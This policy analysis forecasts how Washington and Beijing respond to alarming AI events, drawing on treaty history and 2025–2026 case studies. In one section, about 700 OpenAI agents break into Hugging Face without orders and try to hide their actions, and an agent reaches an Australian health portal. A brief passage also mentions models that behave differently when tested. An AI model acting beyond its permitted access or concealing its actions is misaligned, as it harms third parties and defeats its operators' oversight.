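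The two governments assigned blame without waiting for any of this. In March 2020 a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and President Trump began calling it "the Chinese virus". The UN Security Council didn't pass a resolution asking for ceasefires during the pandemic until July, largely because the US and China were fighting over whether to mention the WHO. Trump accused the WHO of deferring to China and began withdrawing the US from it. President Biden reversed the withdrawal in 2021, and Trump started it again in 2025. Relations had been poor since the trade war of 2018, and 2020 was an election year, so the origin dispute doesn't explain all of this, but it gave each side an accusation that the other couldn't disprove.

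Even so, governments reached some agreements. In May 2020 the WHO's members, including China, adopted by consensus a resolution calling for a search for the animal source and a review of the response. They amended the rules for reporting outbreaks in 2024, also by consensus, although the United States later rejected the changes. In May 2025 they adopted a pandemic treaty, with China in favour and the United States absent.

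None of these texts had to settle where the virus came from. Requiring countries to report the next outbreak promptly makes sense whether the last one began in a market or a laboratory. A ban on risky laboratory research is much harder to negotiate with a government that denies any laboratory was involved. If AI follows the same pattern, an incident channel could survive a dispute about what caused an event, but a joint limit on the kind of system that one side blames probably couldn't.

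### Why AI events are hard to trace

A company that runs a model on its own computers can search its records for the requests that led to an attack, though it may prefer not to find out. The records may also be of little help. Some providers soon delete conversations unless an automatic filter marks them as dangerous, and a filter that failed to stop the misuse may also have failed to mark it. A careful attacker can also split the work among several accounts and models, so that no single record looks alarming.

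The developer of an open-weight model has no such records, because the model runs on other people's machines. The same is true of a stolen copy, and the developer may not know about the theft. If the machines are rented, the firm that owns them may have a name and a payment record, but the name can be false, the server can be in a country that won't cooperate, and the customer can wipe it before anyone asks. If an agent acted without orders, investigators may spend weeks looking for a human instruction that never existed.

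Some patterns in an attack can reveal that AI was used. After a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed of the code changes was a clear sign that the attackers had used AI agents. But speed is enough to answer only the first of the four questions.

To get further, investigators need records from inside the companies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies three kinds: logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. It notes that existing incident reports rely mostly on public data, which leaves out useful but sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning and browser history. It also recommends what developers should keep and give investigators on request. Forecasters can see whether these arrangements are in place before an incident. If a company keeps logs and has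 already agreed to let outsiders read them, investigators will probably reach an answer sooner, and one that a rival government will find harder to dismiss.

Voluntary disclosure also helps in assigning blame. OpenAI recognised the agents as its own about a week after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and outside investigators later published their own account. A state that stole a model and used it for sabotage would have no reason to be as forthcoming.

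### Months for proof, days for opinion

Cyberattacks are the best guide to how long attribution takes, which has ranged from days to months. The FBI named the criminal group behind the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, three days after it began in May 2021. The FBI took 25 days to blame North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, and the White House took about seven months to blame North Korea for WannaCry.

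Formal penalties take even longer. SWP, a Berlin research institute, examined WannaCry and four other cases and found that attribution was slow and that Europeans relied on intelligence from their NATO partners (SWP 2021). According to SWP, months, if not years, pass between an incident and European Union sanctions. For WannaCry the gap was more than three years. SWP's *The Attribution Dividend* distinguishes technical, political and legal attribution. One reason for the delay is that a government whose engineers are already sure who was responsible may still wait for allies, lawyers or a better moment.

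In EuRepoC, a European database of cyber incidents, attribution comes sooner when attackers claim responsibility or officials speak unofficially than when governments make formal or legal accusations. The average time to attribution has fallen over the years. The real fall may be smaller, though, because the recent attacks that take longest to attribute have no attribution yet and so aren't counted in the average.

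The public usually hears about a cyberattack late as well. EuRepoC's *EU Media Reporting Tracker* reports an average delay of eight months between the start of an incident and its media coverage, and a maximum of 108 months. Investigators of a secret intrusion may therefore have a long time to work before the media report it. A blackout is public immediately, so officials must explain it on the first evening.

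Some advocates who plan for AI warning shots claim that the leading media settle within 48 to 72 hours whether people see one bad model or a danger in AI development generally. They cite communications research by Entman and Shanto Iyengar, but that work doesn't establish the number. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, describes how a text makes some aspects of reality stand out and so promotes a particular view of a problem, its cause and its remedy. His article tries to clarify a loose concept and gives no figure in hours or days. Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, argues that television's preference for single cases over background leads viewers to blame individuals for national problems such as poverty and terrorism. His earlier experiments, which Springer and Harwood (2023) summarise, compared the two kinds of story. They are good evidence that coverage affects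 blame, but they don't show how soon blame becomes fixed.

*A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012) provides better support. In its experiment, 547 people received competing arguments about American health care over time, and some could choose what else to read. Those who could choose stuck to the first argument they met and rejected later ones. By contrast, according to The Journalist's Resource, a 2010 experiment that began by asking 1,302 people about the Patriot Act, an American security law, found that most people gave more weight to the latest message when messages came days or weeks apart. But its participants saw only what the researchers showed them. People look for news after a real disaster, so the 2012 experiment is probably the better guide, which would make speaking first an advantage. However, its participants were students and residents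 around one American university, the topic was a long-running domestic argument, and the result doesn't establish a three-day deadline.

Studies of real coverage differ on whether the framing of an event shifts in the first month. Muschert examined 683 news items from the 30 days after the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School in Colorado and found that the focus moved from what had happened to what it meant for the country. Babin found that newspapers' frames stayed fairly consistent over the same length of time after the 2015 church shooting in Charleston, South Carolina. Haider-Markel and Joslyn (2001) showed in two survey experiments that framing could change whom people blamed for Columbine, but people resisted frames that went against their party loyalties, and those who knew most about politics also resisted framing. Senior officials are usually both partisan and well informed, so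 what they suspected of the rival before the event may matter more than the first headlines.

My working assumption is that an early interpretation becomes the leading one within days, but that new evidence can overturn it for some weeks, most easily where officials had no strong suspicion to begin with.

### A checklist for day 1, day 7 and day 30

| Question | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
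| Was AI the cause? | Does anyone with access to the damaged systems say so? | Has a second party examined the logs? | Have outside investigators published evidence? |
| Which system was it? | Has a developer confirmed or denied that it was theirs? | Does the developer's account match the victims' records? | Do specialists in both countries name the same system? |
| Who ran it? | Whom do officials suspect, on or off the record? | Has a server company or the police identified an account? | Do both governments name the same operator? |
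| Did they mean it? | Do leaders say "attack" or "accident"? | Has anyone found an order, or signs that the operator tried to stop the system? | Do both governments use the same word? |

Each answer scores 0 if it is a guess, 1 if the evidence comes from one interested party, and 2 if the other government or independent investigators accept it. Nobody has tested this scale. Its main use is to make forecasters record what officials know separately from what they say.

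Forecasters shouldn't add the four scores together, because a perfect 8 could mean a proven accident or a proven attack. A 2 on the last question raises the forecast for talks if the answer is "accident", and for retaliation and racing if it is "attack". If that score is 0 or 1, forecasters should assume that each government's view of the other is roughly what it was before the event.

In the blackout, the scores on day 1 might be 1, 0, 0 and 0, with one government already talking of an attack. If the company admits on day 7 that the agents were its own and hands over its logs, the first three scores rise to at least 1. The fourth may stay at 0 until someone both governments trust has read the logs.

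## Which proposals, channels and political support already exist?

If investigators prove that the blackout was an accident, ministers must then decide how to respond. In the first few months, they will mostly use the proposals, channels and political support that already exist. Two nuclear accidents and the discovery of the ozone hole show how much difference it can make to have these ready.

### Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Three Mile Island

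Governments adopted the two Chernobyl conventions exactly five months after the explosion, which is very fast for a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based body linked to the United Nations, drafted them. The Soviet Union had been a member since the agency was founded in 1957, so neither Moscow nor Western governments had to rely on a conference called by the other side. The agency employed both nuclear specialists and treaty lawyers, and over decades it had built a network of experts whom both blocs trusted. In 1984 and 1985 it had also published voluntary guidelines on helping after an accident and on warning neighbouring countries, so the negotiators had existing texts to work from.

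No other organisation had all of this. A veto could have blocked action in the UN Security Council, the UN's disaster office dealt with relief rather than reactors, and the OECD, a club of mostly Western economies, didn't include the Soviet Union. Governments could have built a new forum, but probably not in five months. The politics were also favourable. Mikhail Gorbachev had begun a policy of greater openness, and in August Soviet specialists gave a long account in Vienna of what had gone wrong.

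The ozone treaty took much longer to prepare. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the layer of the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. The chemical industry fought regulation for about ten years. In May 1985, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The UN Environment Programme had already been running negotiations for years, and two months earlier governments had signed a framework treaty that required no cuts but included a procedure for adding them later.

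The industry then changed sides. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986, largely because it expected to sell the substitutes. The Reagan administration generally disliked regulation but pushed for a strong treaty, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Its first cuts were modest, but later meetings tightened them, and countries have now phased out about 98 per cent of the chemicals. Scientists settled the cause of the Antarctic hole only after the signing. So a well-prepared proposal can succeed despite some uncertainty about the cause, at least when the companies that would pay for it have stopped objecting.

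The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 did not lead to a treaty. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. Other governments sent observers and revised their own safety rules, and the IAEA later began sending review teams to countries that asked for them. But the harm had stayed inside the United States, and Americans could correct the faults without other countries' consent.

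In December 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and lets them compare their results. After Chernobyl, operators from both Cold War blocs used it as the model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators. A forecaster who scored Three Mile Island on the talks ladder after two years would have recorded nothing, because the association, the accident's main contribution to international safety, came a decade later.

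### Why readiness isn't enough

Chatham House concludes from cases like these that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. Its example is the financial crisis of 2007–08, when governments responded through central banks, finance ministries and the G20, and turned an existing forum on financial stability into a stronger board.

Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, seems to argue the opposite, that major change in the institutions of world order requires a crisis. The First World War led to the League of Nations, the Second to the United Nations, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki to the IAEA. The two claims are compatible because a crisis can take years to produce an institution; the IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima. A forecast with a 180-day deadline should therefore count only what already exists, while a forecast for the next decade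 can allow for institutions that the crisis might produce.

Five conditions recur in the cases where an alarm led to an international agreement. Two of them, clear blame and cross-border harm, depend largely on the event itself. The other three are proposals, channels and political support already in place before the event.

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Ozone hole | Chernobyl | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
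| A body that can convene rivals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but weakened |
| A clear cause | Yes | Strongly suspected | Yes | Disputed |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A solution ready to use | None that needed other states | Yes | Yes, in outline | In part |
| Political incentives to agree | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak between the US and China |
| Result | No treaty | Treaty in about two years | Two conventions in five months | Treaty after five years, without the US |

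The COVID-19 column shows the limit of the rule. The WHO had a legal mandate, experts and nearly every country as a member, but governments competed for vaccines and the two most powerful ones blamed each other. Readiness speeds up an agreement mainly when governments want one.

After the Fukushima accident of 2011, governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan, even though the accident had the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale and the IAEA was at least as well prepared as in 1986. One reason may be that governments had already taken the easy steps. After Chernobyl, they had promised to warn one another of nuclear accidents, so the remaining proposals, such as compulsory inspections, interfered much more with what each country did at home.

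These five conditions may be unreliable for forecasting, because they come from a handful of famous cases and five conditions can fit almost any small set of results. The "political incentives" condition is especially easy to judge as met in hindsight, because anyone who knows that a treaty followed will conclude that the incentives were there. Forecasters should therefore record evidence of these incentives before the event: what leaders have publicly endorsed and funded, and whether the companies that would lose from an agreement still oppose it.

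### What exists for AI in late 2026

AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Chesterman, the UN estimated in 2024 that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred states had joined none. At a UN summit that year, governments had no interest in anything ambitious and almost no money for it. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England led to AI safety institutes on several continents, but within two years Britain and the United States had renamed theirs.

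Washington and Beijing agreed to a bilateral AI dialogue in September 2026. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's UDN, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead it within the framework of the trade talks, and the two sides set its second session for 27 November. The link to the trade talks puts senior officials who already know each other in charge, but it also exposes the dialogue to tariff disputes. The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

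The incident channel that came out of the same summit is still mostly a promise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. If the blackout began tomorrow, an American official might have to decide on the first evening, without an agreed threshold, whether it was serious enough to report to Beijing.

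A working hotline can also fail when governments need it. China suspended one with the United States in August 2022, after the US House Speaker visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two sides agreed to restore it, but they made little use of it afterward, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post. Forecasters should therefore estimate separately whether a channel exists and whether both sides would use it during a dispute.

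The United States and China have few agreed technical facts about AI to negotiate from. In October 2026 James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at Brookings that arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data needed to negotiate. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, describes the discussion. Sputnik reports that Bessent expects the two governments to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release, which could help. But some of the facts they would need don't exist yet in either country, whereas nuclear engineers in 1986 could agree on what a radiation reading meant. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who also spoke at Brookings, suggested working together on how to test a model that behaves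 differently once it detects that it is being tested.

There are also few draft agreements. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The leaders' unwritten November understanding on military AI leaves its main terms undefined. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a person's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm every strike. It adds that China's account of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems.

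The most usable text is the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and President Xi that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A negotiator could extend that promise to other weapons or to the computer systems that warn of an attack. A starting text for a limit on training or releasing dangerous models would be much harder to find. Chesterman considers the absence of red lines on uncontrollable AI the central gap in global governance.

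Almost nothing exists for verification. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the November understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. This matters less for a promise to report AI incidents, which could start without inspectors because a large escape would show up on other countries' networks. Similarly, a state that broke the 1986 promise to report nuclear accidents would risk exposure by its neighbours' radiation detectors. But a secret training run would leave no such evidence abroad, so checking a limit on training would require either access to each other's data centres or records that both sides trusted. An alarming event would make such access more urgent but no easier to arrange.

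A government can warn its rival only about incidents it knows of, so domestic reporting also matters. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and to tell an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 24-hour limit would probably cover a blackout that puts hospitals on generators. But the state would still have to pass the information to the federal officials who deal with Beijing. China has had strict deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, though those rules concern networks, not AI systems as such.

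The main federal instrument is the voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, citing Reuters, lists its deadlines. By the end of 2026, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor for model safety and announce how they will introduce controls to stop models from unexpectedly getting into computer systems. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and an independent committee of each board is to review compliance. These commitments could produce better logs and people qualified to read them, which would help with attribution. But they mainly concern supervision and do little to ensure that the federal government learns of an incident within hours.

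Contacts between experts are stronger than the formal channels. Kyle Chan, a China researcher at Brookings, proposed at the discussion there that the two sides begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, including cases already in the news. He also stressed the importance of the official dialogue, because Chinese participants need a signal from senior leaders before they can engage. Friendships between scientists might therefore help little in a crisis if Beijing has withdrawn that signal.

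The US and Chinese militaries are also meeting more often. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) mentions a working group on crisis communications that met in Washington in early November and another, on unsafe encounters between their forces, that met in Shanghai two weeks later. The officers in these groups could carry an urgent message about AI, though few are likely to specialize in it.

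Trump and Xi both support talking, but in Shenzhen in November Xi asked for coordination on safety while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). On that trip, according to VOA, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said that it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it". These positions leave room for warnings and joint statements, but little for an international regulator unless an event changes Trump's mind. Much also depends on the two men personally. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and Trump has about two years left in office.

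All this makes the next alarm more likely to produce a message through the channel, an extra meeting or a joint statement, but not much more likely to produce a verified limit. Only new steps count when the forecast is scored. The dialogue and the channel were the easy steps, and once governments have taken them, the next ones are harder, as they were after Fukushima. Better preparation could therefore lead to fewer new low-level steps after an incident, even as it makes the response faster.

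### Plans for racing are ready too

Officials who want to race after an alarm will have more existing measures to build on. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It took effect three days later, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

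That same autumn, the two militaries were trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents. Beijing had revealed it after the September summit, and in early December The Korea Times still reported slow progress and differing views within the American administration. Comparing this with the chip rule is a little unfair, because officials had argued about the rule for a long time before they announced it, but that earlier work is part of what makes the department ready to act again. It has the staff, the legal powers and a published text to which it can add more countries or kinds of chip, and it doesn't need Beijing to sign anything.

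The outlines of a crash programme also exist. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" effort to reach AGI. A year later Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, which combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and data for AI-driven science. Genesis is a research programme, not an emergency effort to build AGI, but a president who wanted such an effort could expand it faster than set up a new agency. Congress would still have to approve any very large funding.

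The American and Chinese militaries have AI programmes. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force, with named projects and deadlines. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. If either side concluded from an alarming event that the other had pulled ahead, its generals could ask to expand its existing programmes.

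Beijing can also retaliate quickly against new American restrictions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China could reimpose its controls on rare earths or resume its suspended ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension was due to expire in late November. Either step would turn an American reaction to an AI event into a wider economic fight, and could end the AI dialogue along with the trade talks.

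Sometimes the same people are responsible for both talks and restrictions. Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and his department helped draft the latest chip restrictions. After the Shenzhen meeting, he praised the understanding on military AI but also said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). After an alarming event, he could pursue both talks and restrictions, and he could tighten chip restrictions first because that takes less time.

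Still, plans for racing can stall. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was taking too long to restrict certain chips, and American media reported that Trump had put off tougher limits. When reporters asked about the divisions in his administration, Trump said, according to Head Topics, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." Forecasters should therefore check the diplomatic calendar as well as the list of draft rules. An event in the week before a summit might delay new controls, while the same event a month later would not.

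## What Washington and Beijing did after the AI alarms of 2025 and 2026

Three AI events alarmed at least one of the two governments between January 2025 and July 2026. A Chinese company released a strong and cheap model, an American company built one with unusual hacking skills, and a swarm of American AI agents broke into another company's systems without being told to. Steps toward racing followed all three events, and talks followed the last two. But Washington and Beijing had taken both kinds of step before the first event, so an account of what they did has to start earlier.

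### Before the alarms

In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed to open government talks on AI. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious about setting up a "red phone" for AI emergencies. The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 (talks, rung 2: a dialogue) and went badly. Four attendees told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

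Six months later, in Peru, the two presidents nevertheless agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the wording, so this counts as a written limit (talks, rung 4). Both could easily accept it, since neither government was known to want AI to make that decision. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on anything about AI.

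Chip export controls are a step on the racing ladder. The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the controls in October 2023 and December 2024. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, it issued a rule to ration these chips across most of the world. Only the 2023 round came soon after a surprise, the release of a Huawei phone whose Chinese-made chip was better than Washington had expected. Because the other rounds came without one, a new American chip control in the months after an alarm is weak evidence that the alarm caused it.

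### DeepSeek's R1, January 2025

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It performed about as well as the best publicly available American reasoning model, and DeepSeek claimed that the final training run of R1's base model had cost less than $6 million. Investors reacted a week later, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

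Washington reasonably took this as news about a rival, because R1 had harmed only investors. Everyone knew that DeepSeek had built R1, but Americans disputed how. OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation, and others suspected that DeepSeek had used banned chips. Washington was also more ready to race than to talk, since the chip controls were already in force and the new Trump administration wanted fewer rules for AI companies. Sullivan says he advised Trump's team to continue the dialogue with Beijing, and that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

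Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry on 27 January (racing, rung 1: rhetoric). Two larger steps that month probably weren't responses to R1, because they came before markets reacted to it. Trump presented Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, on 21 January, and ordered officials to clear away rules that might slow American AI on 23 January. In February, China signed the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, but the United States refused to.

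The clearest candidate for a response came in April, when Washington began requiring licences to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier controls (racing, rung 3: export controls). Officials had started discussing this within days of the market fall. But April was also the height of a tariff war in which each government was looking for ways to hurt the other. In July, still within 180 days of R1's release, the administration agreed to let H20 sales resume, and in December it allowed sales of the stronger H200. The ladder records only the highest new step, so it leaves out this retreat. A forecaster who correctly predicted rung 3 could still have been badly wrong about American policy at the end of the year.

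R1 was good news in Beijing. Xi included DeepSeek's founder in a televised meeting with leading entrepreneurs in February, and in April he told the Politburo to pursue self-reliance in AI. In August the government published a plan to spread AI through the whole economy, which counts as racing at rung 2 (funding and looser rules at home). The plan fits what Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told the Los Angeles Times about China's strategy. He said the Chinese see several races and care more about using AI in factories and services than about reaching AGI first.

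Washington and Beijing held no talks on AI's dangers in 2025. China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July, but this was an offer to all countries rather than a joint step with Washington. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October, they agreed on a trade truce. China's account of the meeting mentioned AI as a possible field for cooperation, but neither government followed up for half a year.

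### Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. People in industry and government regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into banks, hospitals and government databases.

American officials saw Anthropic's model as a danger that their own industry had produced, which made it hard to treat as a foreign threat. Chinese specialists saw the danger too, but many also saw how far ahead the Americans were. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair". Attribution was simple, since Anthropic had announced the model itself and no attack had taken place.

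Washington and Beijing were readier for talks than they had been in 2025, mostly because Trump was about to visit Beijing. Officials also had the old idea of a red-phone hotline, but they had little political support. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said in May that "almost no" American policymakers supported formal discussions with China on governing AI, because they believed the winner of the race would take everything.

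Even so, the administration changed course. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that there had been quiet discussions before the trip about reviving an emergency channel. One senior official said that the White House wanted such a channel but had not decided what it would look like. Accounts differ on what the two presidents agreed in May, though neither of the two cited here describes an outcome that reaches rung 2. Chow (2026) writes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety after the summit, with few details. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* describes the dialogue as an idea that the presidents discussed but did not formalise.

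Washington took racing steps in the same months. In April the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models (racing, rung 1), but did not claim that the Chinese government had approved them. In June Washington limited foreign access to Anthropic's models, and it had eased the ban on Mythos by 11 July. Export controls on models belong on rung 3 of the racing ladder, but one of the officials' motives for this control had little to do with winning. They feared that Mythos would help people carry out cyberattacks. A control can both protect the public and hold back a rival, and the ladder doesn't distinguish between these purposes.

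### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

In mid-July, during a test at OpenAI, about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide what they were doing. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. Both incidents did far less damage than the imagined blackout, but in both, agents acted outside the limits their operators had set.

Of the three alarms, this one was the nearest to a shared-harm event, because no state had attacked another and a Chinese laboratory could have had the same accident. Most of the attribution was also finished early, since OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July and outside investigators reported in late August. This time the diplomats had a meeting to prepare for. Reuters reported on 22 July that the two countries would hold AI talks in September. AsiaOne's copy of the story, *US, China to hold AI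 talks in September, sources say* (2026), describes the talks as a significant outcome of the May summit.

On 8 September, before the talks could begin, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Washington had not blamed the Chinese government in April, but the agencies now wrote that the copying had probably gone on with its "awareness". Beijing called the accusation groundless. The accusation counts only as rhetoric on the racing ladder, but it gave China an obvious excuse to stay away from the talks.

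Bessent met He Lifeng in New York. On 20 September, Bessent announced the AI dialogue and said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry counts the meeting as the dialogue's first session. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the session was part of the eighth round of trade consultations between the two countries, which also covered tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of an earlier trade arrangement. Named officials had now met as planned (talks, rung 2).

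Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced on 26 September that the two countries had agreed to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had published much the same in a fact sheet the night before.

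Several specialists have suggested what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission, which describes the July attack fairly well. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on a threshold. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on grave damage to people or the economy, such as an unintended AI cyberattack that disables a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks.

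Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made the best case for the channel when he told The Straits Times that the two sides can set it up without trusting each other, as long as they admit that they share some weaknesses. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, agreed that the channel was readily achievable but doubted that the two sides would use it well, and he expected little change in their competition.

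Rung 3 of the talks ladder requires a working line, and the one promised at the September summit wasn't working by mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the two governments were still relying largely on direct contact between senior officials. On a strict reading, the summit therefore stays at rung 2.

### A chip rule and a summit in the same week

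Bessent set out the American position in a speech on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but that neither country should have illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Two days later, a China Daily editorial complained that Washington was calling for cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China.

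On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and Qatar, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which included a promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. The next day the Commerce Department issued the rule against Chinese use of advanced chips through data centres abroad (racing, rung 3). The rule could matter a good deal, though much depends on how strictly the United States enforces it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres overseas by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

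Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and reached an unwritten understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI. Bessent, the source for this, described the understanding in two ways in a single interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, but also that no "major" military operation should begin without a human. Under the second version, an army could still let machines choose thousands of small targets. The Chinese version, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from Xinhua, is vaguer still and refers only to keeping AI under human control.

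The understanding falls short of rung 4, which requires a limit in a published text. It counts as rung 1 because each government publicly named the loss of human control as a danger to avoid. The nuclear understanding of 2024 ranks higher, even though it covers far fewer decisions.

Trump's remarks that week are hard to reconcile. He told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulation, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But at the regional summit in Shenzhen, he promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Perhaps he meant that each country should regulate its own companies, or he may not have settled on a view.

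Beijing has refused to slow down. The Straits Times reported in September that Beijing insists it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could limit its ability to catch up with the United States. This position is consistent with what its delegation did in Geneva, and it helps explain which proposals have succeeded. An alert channel and a promise about human control do almost nothing to hold back a country that is behind, whereas a limit on training large models would preserve the American lead. Trump has not offered to slow down either. When he agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the United States in front.

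UDN had dated the next round of the AI dialogue to 27 November, but news coverage up to 4 December doesn't establish whether it took place. An article of 24 November in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described it as a future event. The two sides may have met quietly or postponed the session, so a forecaster should leave it unscored. Earlier, on 8 October, a reporter had asked China's Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet, and the spokeswoman referred him to the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

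The trade truce had survived the dispute over chips as of early December. China's commerce ministry said that the November rule violated the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its suspension of the curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, and a Chinese airline ordered 50 Boeing jets. Washington then warned companies about the risks of doing business in China. On 1 December the ministry responded with a list of grievances that included the chip rule, American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, and draft rules to limit American investment in China, as Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reports. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia. It would be their fourth meeting of the year.

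### Did the alarms cause the talks?

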